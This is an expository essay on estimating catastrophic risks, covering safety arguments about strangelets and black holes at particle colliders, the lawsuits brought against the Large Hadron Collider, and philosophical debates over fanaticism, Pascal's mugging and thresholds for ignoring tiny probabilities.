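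Kent multiplied that bound by the world population of about 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula called the multiplication "absurd". The arithmetic is correct, but its result is easy to misread.

### Upper bounds and estimates

An upper bound is the highest probability that the evidence leaves open, whereas an estimate is a judgement of what the probability is. The evidence from exploding stars is consistent with a risk of one in 50 million, but also with a risk of zero. Kent says the risk is zero if current theory is correct. So 120 is the largest number of expected deaths that this evidence allows, and someone who also finds the theoretical arguments convincing should expect far fewer.

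The physicists misread their bounds too. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound was a risk of up to one in 50 million for each ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs, so the bound allows for the Earth to be destroyed about once, on average, in that time.

The lunar bounds are also weaker than they sound. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the reviewers' figures correspond to one killer strangelet being expected over the Moon's lifetime, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher. Kent also corrects his own earlier statements of the reviewers' weakest bound, which were wrong by a factor of two.

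A bound also depends on its assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound must be at least as confident in every assumption behind it as in the bound itself. Scientists normally ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, because they would get little done otherwise, but a 1% chance of error is alarming in an argument that an experiment won't end the world. He recommends having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws in the argument.

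He took the second role himself and found several gaps. For example, a strangelet might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made in space would then decay before reaching a star, so astronomers would see nothing unusual, but one made in a laboratory could last long enough to destroy the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their revised version.

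### Evidence from survivors

The reviewers were more confident that the collider would not cause vacuum decay. In this speculative scenario, a point in empty space changes to a more stable state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already occurred close enough to affect us. Dividing the collider's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay.

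But if one of those earlier collisions had triggered vacuum decay, nobody would be here to estimate the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such catastrophes are. Even if catastrophes typically sterilised each part of the universe every 10,000 years, observers on a very lucky planet could look back on billions of years without one.

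Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this bias for most of the dangers by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter, and many stars are very old. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often catastrophes such as vacuum decay occur. If vacuum decay were common, most regions that survived long enough to contain observers would have produced their planets much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike any one place less than about once in a billion years. They put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion, because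 the Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times more likely than colliders to cause such a catastrophe.

Kent disputed this in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its next billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date gives no evidence about the danger unless the danger can also prevent planets from forming. This is a good objection for asteroids and strangelets, but it is weaker for vacuum decay, which would presumably stop planets from forming in any region it reached. Vacuum decay was also the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the formation date as evidence.

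His other objection is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review showed only that natural collisions were ten times more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would raise the annual bound to one in 10 billion.

Ord and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that expert safety arguments do contain flaws. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published the problem, and their correction was also disputed.

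### Three arguments about black holes

Another worry was that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might create a black hole. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that a respected theorist questioned the following year.

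Johnson suspects that the physicists had decided on the answer in advance. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a later safety report, calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion" because the same evidence from cosmic rays counted against every new worry. That is a respectable reason to expect the same answer each time. Even so, the history suggests that the chance of a flaw in any one version of the argument was well above one in 1,000.

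The 2008 version of the argument was much stronger. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first argued that quantum mechanics requires a TeV-scale black hole to evaporate, probably in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, and that several lines of theory support this.

Giddings and Mangano then supposed that black holes don't evaporate. Most of those made in collisions would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, and their charge would have slowed these black holes until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Since the Earth and the Sun have survived, a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens.

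Finally, they supposed that it happens anyway. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival wouldn't show that slower ones from a collider were safe. How fast a trapped black hole grew would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions changed the force of gravity:

| Distance below which gravity changes | What would happen | Why it isn't a danger |
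|---|---|---|
| Less than about 20 nanometres | A black hole in the Earth would grow very slowly | The Sun would die first |
| More than about 1.5 nanometres | Black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them | Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old |

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano made the assumption least favourable to their conclusion wherever something was uncertain. For example, they assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star.

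Several arguments are better than one because all of them have to be wrong for the danger to be real. If each of these three had one chance in 100 of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. If a single mistake could undermine all three, that chance could be as high as one in 100.

The possible mistakes in these arguments are partly related. The arguments about charge and about white dwarfs both use cosmic rays, so an error about cosmic rays could damage both. The same two physicists did all the calculations, and one of them, Mangano, was employed by CERN. But the theory that black holes evaporate is closely related to the theory of how they lose their charge. If the first theory is wrong and black holes don't evaporate, they might well stay charged too, and then the argument from the survival of the Earth and the Sun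 would still work.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability of disaster. According to Johnson, Mangano did say in a talk that a particular white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving if dangerous black holes were possible. That figure depends on the model of white dwarfs being right, and even a one in a trillion chance that the model is wrong would be vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson also cites a report that CERN told its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero. Zero is a reasonable value for the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, but the public would have taken it as the overall probability.

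### If the argument is wrong

The overall risk depends heavily on P(X given not-A), the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion and has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed:

| Chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
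| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

Records of past mistakes can help estimate how often arguments fail, but not how likely a catastrophe is when the argument ruling it out is wrong. Often the only way to judge that is to examine the mechanism, by setting the safety argument aside and asking what else would have to be true for the harm to happen. Ord and colleagues answer the charge that their formula could justify any fear by pointing out that nobody can name a chain of causes leading from a dropped pencil to a catastrophe.

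Even if the evidence from the Moon were worthless, all five of Kent's conditions would still have to hold for strangelets to cause a catastrophe. Jaffe and colleagues make this point, saying that the assumptions needed to invalidate their bounds wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This is fair if the mistake is about how fast strangelets travel through the Moon. A mistake in the theory of strange matter would be more serious, because we rely on the same theory to expect that strangelets would be unstable or positively charged.

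The word "flaw" also has to mean the same thing throughout the formula. If it includes every copying error, most long papers are flawed, but hardly any of those errors give us reason to think a catastrophe is more likely. If it includes only mistakes that undermine the conclusion, flaws are rarer and matter more. Combining the high rate of minor errors with the danger from serious ones would exaggerate the risk.

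Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

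Much of that argument comes from the mechanism. Even if the evidence from white dwarfs were useless, the LHC couldn't make a dangerous black hole unless extra dimensions brought black holes within its reach, the black holes failed to evaporate, and they lost their charge anyway. If these conditions had chances of one in 10, one in 100 and one in 10, each given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.01%, well below the limit. These numbers are invented, but Giddings and Mangano report that most physicists consider a failure to evaporate "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible", so one in 100 is generous to the critics. A reader who distrusts the physicists' theory altogether would have less reason to accept any of these figures.

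### Mistakes in the alarm

Arguments that something is dangerous can also be wrong. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, which describes black holes that would survive at first and later give off harmful amounts of radiation. He argued that the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars couldn't rule them out.

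In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) repeated Plaga's calculation of how much power the black hole would give off. Plaga got about 10¹⁶ watts, but they got about 10⁻⁷ watts, which is smaller by a factor of 10²³. They said he had used the ordinary relationship between a black hole's mass and its radius in a situation where extra dimensions would change it. Plaga maintains that the results differ only because the two sides made different assumptions about microscopic black holes. Johnson notes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's arguments but not all of them.

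The formula applies to alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones. Suppose a paper implies a 10% chance of disaster from black holes, and a reader gives its argument one chance in 1,000 of being sound. If the reader puts the risk when the argument is unsound, P(X given not-A), at one in a million, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. That is a thousand times lower than the paper's figure but a hundred times higher than the reader's figure without the paper, so an alarm that is probably wrong can still deserve a careful reply. But a reader who has already included the same black holes in P(X given not-A) shouldn't add them again.

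### The collider suits

Several people asked courts to stop the LHC, and most of the judges never had to assess the physics. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how a Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty protects CERN from legal action there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.

The retired nuclear safety officer Walter Wagner and the Spanish writer Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to challenge American agencies that were helping to pay for the Large Hadron Collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because her court had no jurisdiction, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner had no right to sue without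 a credible threat of harm, and that a "speculative fear of future harm" wasn't enough. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the judges also found he had sued the wrong party, since the American government doesn't control the collider.

Germany's Constitutional Court came closer to asking about the mechanism when it refused to hear a woman's complaint because she hadn't supported it well enough (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges said she hadn't coherently explained how the disaster she feared would happen. Requiring such an explanation is a sensible way to exclude claims like the idea that dropping a pencil could cause a catastrophe. But the requirement is harder for an outsider to meet in particle physics, where, by CERN's own account, half the world's specialists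 go to CERN for their research.

A later German ruling relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports to conclude that a hazard was impossible according to the state of science, as described in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. That conclusion depends on the reports being sound.

Johnson thinks judges can do better without becoming physicists. He suggests they consider whether the scientists have a stake in the experiment, what pressures their colleagues put on them, and how many debatable choices the safety argument contains. These factors can help a court judge P(not-A), but it would still need someone who understands the physics to judge what would happen if the argument failed.

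## Deciding whether a probability is too small to count

After correcting an estimate for bias and error, a decision-maker may be left with a probability of one in ten million, or one in a trillion. Expected value theory multiplies the probability by the stakes, however small the probability is. Expected utility theory, which is closely related, multiplies it by "utility", a measure of how much an outcome counts that needn't rise in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of rational choice.

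Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a case in which multiplying probability by value seems to give the wrong answer. A donor can save a thousand lives for certain by giving to an anti-malaria charity, or fund research on a mythical substance that might lead to an astronomical number of happy lives. If that number is large enough, the research has the higher expected value, however unlikely it is to work. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even the tiniest chance of a valuable enough outcome can be better than any modest certainty. The best-known alternative is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero.

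### Where to put the threshold

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 as the threshold below which a probability is too small to count. According to *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010), he chose it because a 56-year-old man doesn't worry about dying today, and Buffon's mortality tables put the chance of that at about one in 10,000. The historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people ignore this risk, but in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* he called their calm the result of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would feel easy if a public lottery were about to pick one victim from ten thousand tickets, and one of them had our name on it.

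According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1939 that a probability of one in a million is negligible on the human scale, one in 10¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth, and one in 10⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. He later explained that a Parisian had about one chance in a million of dying in traffic on any given day, and that people would think a man mad if he stayed indoors to avoid that risk. The threshold for the Earth is lower because so many people live on it.

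In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. The philosopher Kosonen reports in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that Monton suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion for ignoring small probabilities, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 51 times in a row. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason.

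The thresholds give different verdicts on the asteroid and on Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugger:

| Threshold | Ignore anything below | Asteroid, 1 in a billion a year | Mugger, 1 in 10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, for a reason like Buffon's | 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Borel, human scale | 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore |
| Borel, scale of the Earth | 1 in a quadrillion | Count | Ignore |
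| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Ignore |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | Count | Count |

Regulators also disregard risks below a threshold, a practice named after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as its cutoff for residues of animal drugs in meat, and other agencies have used similar figures. Part of the motive was practical, because American statutes often impose absolute requirements that no regulator could realistically meet, as Fiksel notes in *De Minimis Risk*. In 1987 a federal court held the FDA to one of these requirements, a ban on colour additives that cause cancer. The court rejected two dyes, although the FDA put the lifetime risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion.

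If all 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, about 340 would get it, or roughly four a year. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million at once has a similar expected toll, 340 deaths. But regulators chose the one-in-a-million cutoff for scattered illnesses, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a danger that could end a country.

### The devil's tickets

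Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a high price. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which looks like an excellent trade. He then makes more offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

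| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 13,800 | 10¹³·⁸⁰⁰ | About 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The devil talks fast, and after an hour the person has made 50,000 trades. They die that night.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any benefit that is certain.
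2. A large enough increase in a benefit can always make up for a slight drop in its probability.
3. Enough slight drops will bring the probability as close to zero as the devil likes.
4. If each ticket is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

So a tiny chance of something vast is better than the certain benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the second or fourth step, because the third is only arithmetic.

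Rejecting the fourth step means having intransitive preferences, which can form a cycle. Someone might prefer each ticket to the one before it but also prefer the first to the last. The devil could then charge them a small fee for each swap until they had paid to get back their original ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting the second step "timidity". Any strict threshold leads to timidity. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of saving ten people beats a 0.99-in-a-million chance of saving everyone on Earth.

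Timidity also causes trouble at higher probabilities. On a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000 if it switches on, except for a 1% chance that it then fails and saves only 999, which is surely an improvement. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it fails, so it has a 9.9% chance of saving anyone. A timid theorist has to say that some modification made the machine no better, even though it multiplied the number saved by ten if the machine works and at worst saved one fewer person.

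Ordinary caution about risk doesn't solve the problem. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose someone squares the probability, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. The devil can easily make up for this by offering a prize a million times larger.

### An argument for fanaticism and a reply

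Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out an argument in which Hayden Wilkinson compares a guaranteed modest benefit with a tiny chance of a huge one. Nobody knows how much good there is in the rest of the universe, and Wilkinson adds this unknown amount to both options. If the amount is uncertain enough, in the right way, the modest benefit hardly changes the chance that the total reaches any particular level. The long shot can then give at least as good a chance of reaching every level and a better chance of reaching some, which seems to make it clearly better.

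Suppose someone could learn how much good the rest of the universe contains. If the long shot is better while the amount is unknown, it should be better for at least one amount they might discover. But that amount shouldn't affect the choice, just as a donor comparing two charities doesn't need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. So the long shot must be better for every amount, and fanaticism is true.

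Jeffrey Russell found a problem with this argument using the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 lives saved if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite, although most games end quickly. When Buffon had a child play a version for money 2,048 times, the average prize was about five écus.

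A fanatic values a ticket for this game above any finite number of lives. Russell considers a second game that always saves one more life than the first, so it must be better. The second game always ends up saving a finite number of lives, though, so whatever its result, the fanatic would rather have a new ticket for the first game. But then the principle Wilkinson used about learning the unknown amount implies that the second game can't be better.

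So if fanaticism is true, two of the principles Wilkinson used to argue for it contradict each other. His argument can't be sound, though fanaticism might still be true for another reason. The contradiction could also cost a fanatic money. Someone holding a ticket for the second game knows they will later pay $100 to swap its result for a ticket to the first. To prevent that swap, they would pay $50 now to keep what they already have. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive and quotes Russell's remark that the ethics of huge numbers is "deeply weird and full of surprises".

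Christian Tarsney uses the same uncertainty about the rest of the universe to defend people who refuse long shots. He explores a rule that requires an option only if it gives at least as good a chance as the alternatives of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Extreme long shots often fail this test, so the rule lets people refuse them, though it doesn't forbid taking them. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, Tarsney has suggested that in practice people might be free to ignore probabilities below about one in a billion, with the exact figure depending on how uncertain they are about everything else.

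### Putting a limit on value

Another way out is to suppose that utility has an upper limit. The standard axioms of expected utility theory require such a limit, so it is the orthodox view among decision theorists. For illustration, suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is:

*N* ÷ (*N* + 10 billion)

This utility approaches 1 as *N* grows but never reaches it. Saving one person for certain has a utility of about one in 10 billion. The mugger can promise any number of lives, but at a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, his offer is worth at most a millionth as much as saving that one person. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people is worth more than saving four people for certain. A decision-maker using this formula could therefore refuse the mugger and still spend money on protection against asteroids.

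The drawback appears when the stakes are large and likely. By the same formula, saving 90 billion people for certain has a utility of 0.9, so it beats an 89% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Kosonen describes a worse case, a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first creates a vast number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the first option's utility on heads is already near the limit, the extra headache can outweigh all the extra lives.

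The limit also makes distant events relevant. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world could already be close to the limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then have almost no value, which is very hard to believe.

The result also depends on where the limit is set. If we replace the 10 billion in the formula with 10²⁰, a large enough promise from the mugger is worth as much as saving about 10,000 lives for certain. Nobody knows how to find the right number, and choosing one so that the mugger's offer is rejected assumes that it should be rejected.

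### A thousand small risks

A more practical problem with thresholds is that many risks below the threshold can add up to one above it. Suppose a government ignores risks below one in a million, and a thousand companies each propose an activity with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Every proposal passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold.

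Time raises the same difficulty, because dividing a danger into shorter periods makes each probability smaller. The man who ignores a one-in-10,000 chance of dying today has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year if he faces the same risk every day, and he would be foolish not to make a will. Kosonen notes that even if a devastating pandemic were likely this century, the chance of one between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 might be tiny, and so might the chance for every other hour.

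In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that any threshold for ignoring small risks has one of two problems. If people apply it to each risk separately, they may ignore a person's certain death, because certain death can consist of many unlikely ways to die. If they apply it to all the risks together, they first have to estimate every small risk. Ordinary people lack the time and information to do that, and the threshold was supposed to make it unnecessary.

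Yoaav Isaacs makes a related argument, which Kaczmarek cites, that people who neglect small probabilities will accept enormous risks for tiny rewards. Suppose someone is offered a penny to spin a wheel with ten million slots, nearly all of them fatal, each in a slightly different way. If each slot counts as a separate outcome, the probability of each is below a threshold of one in a million, and the spinner has no reason to refuse the penny.

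Defenders of discounting have tried several repairs, and Kosonen compares the main versions:

| Version | What it ignores | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Any outcome below the threshold | Dividing outcomes finely enough makes all of them negligible |
| Lexical | The same outcomes, except to break ties | It can still rank an option too low when another is worse in every respect |
| State | Any state of the world below the threshold | Preferences can go round in a circle |
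| Tail | The very best and very worst outcomes, up to the threshold | People can end up paying for something they could have kept for free |

Tail discounting handles the wheel example best. It ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, so the fatal slots are considered together and nearly all of them still count. It could also help with the thousand companies if the government considers the total risk the world faces, not only the risk each company adds. The first ten companies' risks would together reach the one-in-a-million limit, and the risk from every later company would count. But the risk from the first ten would still be ignored, only because they applied early.

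Another reply is to judge repeated choices as one policy. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to driving, where the chance of dying is about one in a million per 500 miles, or one in 500 million per mile. A driver who ignores risks below one in 100 million would wear a seatbelt for a 500-mile journey but not for 500 separate one-mile journeys. Over a lifetime, though, the chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so the driver should decide once whether to wear a seatbelt and stick to that decision.

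This works well for one driver but less well for the thousand companies, since none of them controls the others. A regulator who licenses all of them could limit the total probability and divide it among them. If the total must stay below one in a million, each company's limit is one in a billion. The regulator still has to decide which activities belong in the group and estimate how many more companies will apply later.

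The same essay recommends a gradual cutoff, so that a probability just above the threshold counts for almost nothing and the jump between 1.01 and 0.99 in a million is less abrupt. A gradual cutoff doesn't settle how to group risks. A chance just above the threshold also still outweighs any chance below it, however large the prize attached to the smaller chance, which the essay's author regards as the purpose of a threshold.

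Nicholas Smith defends the weaker claim that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) replaces the probability threshold with a non-probabilistic idea of risk, based on how abnormal an outcome would be. Stefánsson and Lundgren's *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who defend thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice.

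The most convincing defence of a probability cutoff is practical. An agency can't investigate everything, and a cutoff is a quick way to decide what to look at first. The agency should drop it when many small risks have the same cause or when the stakes are unusually high. This defence doesn't justify ignoring a risk that somebody has already estimated and could cheaply reduce.

### Ordinary one-in-a-million risks

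In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. Barrett similarly compares decision theory to a physical theory that works at everyday scales but falters at extreme speeds. If they are right, it matters whether real catastrophes fall within the range where decision theory still works.

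People routinely act on probabilities of around one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and airliners can land safely on the remaining engine, so an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots in simulators to handle engine failure, and crews plan for it before each take-off. Hardly anyone regards these precautions as giving in to Pascal's mugging.

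Flying is a repeated risk, however. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each would mean over 30 crashes a year. Anyone who judges a policy by its total effect would want to prevent those crashes, whatever they thought about a single gamble at the same odds. Asteroid defence is a better comparison with other catastrophes, because a large impact would happen once and its annual probability is far below one in a million.

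Another objection, from *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is that buying a seatbelt or bicycle helmet doesn't commit anyone to fanaticism. These precautions cost almost nothing, whereas a fanatic would give up any amount for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. The objection is right, so everyday precautions can't prove fanaticism, but they do make it hard to dismiss a one-in-a-million risk just because it is small. If a precaution costs too much, the ordinary calculation will show that.

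The paradoxes need enormous stakes as well as small probabilities. About 8 billion people are alive, which limits how many a catastrophe could kill now:

| Chance of killing everyone alive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Less than one millionth |

A decision-maker who counts only people now alive has little need for a threshold, because multiplying a probability as small as the one in Pascal's mugging by the number of those lives at stake already gives a negligible expected loss.

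The same difficulty arises with future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that there could be 10²⁴ future people. If preventing extinction would save all of them, a project that cut the risk by one in 10²⁰ would save 10,000 lives in expectation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* favors ignoring a probability that small and giving the money to a charity that helps people now. Anyone who disagrees is relying on the kind of reasoning that Beckstead and Thomas showed to be troublesome. A project that cut the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation among people now alive, so people wouldn't have to settle this disagreement to decide whether to fund it.

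### The chance of making a difference

Two different probabilities can be tiny. One is the baseline risk, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens if the decision-maker does nothing. The other is the chance that their action prevents it:

difference made = P(catastrophe without the action) − P(catastrophe with the action)

The probability to judge is how much an action would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war, and a stranger offers to prevent it with a spell in return for your wallet. The offer is still a Pascal's mugging, because the spell almost certainly won't work. Conversely, halving a risk of one in 10,000 reduces it by one in 20,000, which is far more than most projects could achieve against a much likelier danger. An action can also increase the overall risk if it creates a new one.

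Voting shows why a small difference in probability may still matter. In an election with 10 million voters and two candidates, the baseline risk that the worse one wins might be 50%, while the chance that a single vote decides the result is perhaps one in 10 million. If the better candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 15 million residents, the total benefit is $1.5 billion, and one vote for that candidate is worth $150 in expectation.

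In a country ten times larger, one vote is about ten times less likely to decide the election, but ten times as many people benefit, so the vote is still worth about $150. Yet voters who applied a threshold of one in a million would consider the result in a small town's election and ignore it in a national one. If the worse candidate is 30 points ahead, the baseline risk that they win is close to 100%, but one vote makes almost no difference to it.

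Kosonen thinks the strongest reason that people who ignore tiny probabilities could give for ignoring existential risks is that they have only a small chance of making a difference. She responds with an example in which many separate defence systems could try to stop an asteroid. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with its own owner and a one in 2 million chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if each owner ignores probabilities below one in a million, and firing costs a little, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

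Discounters could avoid this by considering what all the owners can do together. Kosonen replies that they would then also have to consider what everyone working to prevent a catastrophe can do together, and the chance that this combined effort succeeds may be well above the threshold. Her reply is persuasive for a government that controls all the launchers, but less so for a single owner, who can't make the others fire.

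Expected value theory gives that owner an answer without any grouping. Even if everyone else fires, there is about a 0.7% chance that they all miss. The chance that this one launcher saves the world is therefore about one in 300 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, firing it saves about 27 people in expectation.

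## What a mechanism adds once the probability is fixed

Suppose each of two hazards has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people this year. Scientists can explain step by step how one of them would do it. Nobody knows how the other would, but after weighing all the evidence, the scientists give it the same probability. A government could eliminate either hazard for $1 million. On a strict view, it has no reason to prefer eliminating one over the other.

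The argument is that a causal story is evidence about how likely the harm is, and the scientists have already used it to estimate the probability. Letting it influence the choice as well would count it twice and could waste money that would save lives elsewhere. If removing the explained hazard cost $2 million and removing the unexplained one cost $1 million, an agency that favoured explained hazards might pay twice as much to prevent the same expected loss.

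This argument assumes that one number captures all the evidence, that nobody can learn more before choosing, that the response works equally well on both hazards, and that only results matter. These assumptions rarely all hold for real hazards.

### Which choice is the dangerous one

Ord and colleagues dismissed the worry about dropping a pencil because dropping it seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. A mechanism can give us a reason to choose between two such options by showing which one makes the harm more likely.

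Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, extend this reply to Pascal's mugging. They continue Bostrom's dialogue by adding a stranger, who suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused to pay. They call this the "many muggers" response, after the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, who might reward different people. The mugger tricks Pascal by mentioning one remote possibility, so that Pascal includes it in his calculation and leaves out the opposite one.

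Hiller and Hasan think some small probabilities don't cancel. Their mugger points out that Pascal's fear of being knocked out also consists of countless tiny possibilities, one for each quadrillionth of a second. But stepping backwards makes every one of them less likely, and no opposing possibility offsets that. Similarly, the emissions from one car journey could conceivably improve the world, but they are more likely to make it worse.

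It is harder to show that an opposite possibility exactly cancels the mugger's offer. In Bostrom's story, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, in return for a wallet worth one. Suppose refusing might bring the same reward from someone else. Refusing is then better only if that reward is at least 99% as likely as the mugger's. If both rewards become 1,000 times larger, the threshold rises to 99.999%, and nobody can compare outlandish possibilities that precisely.

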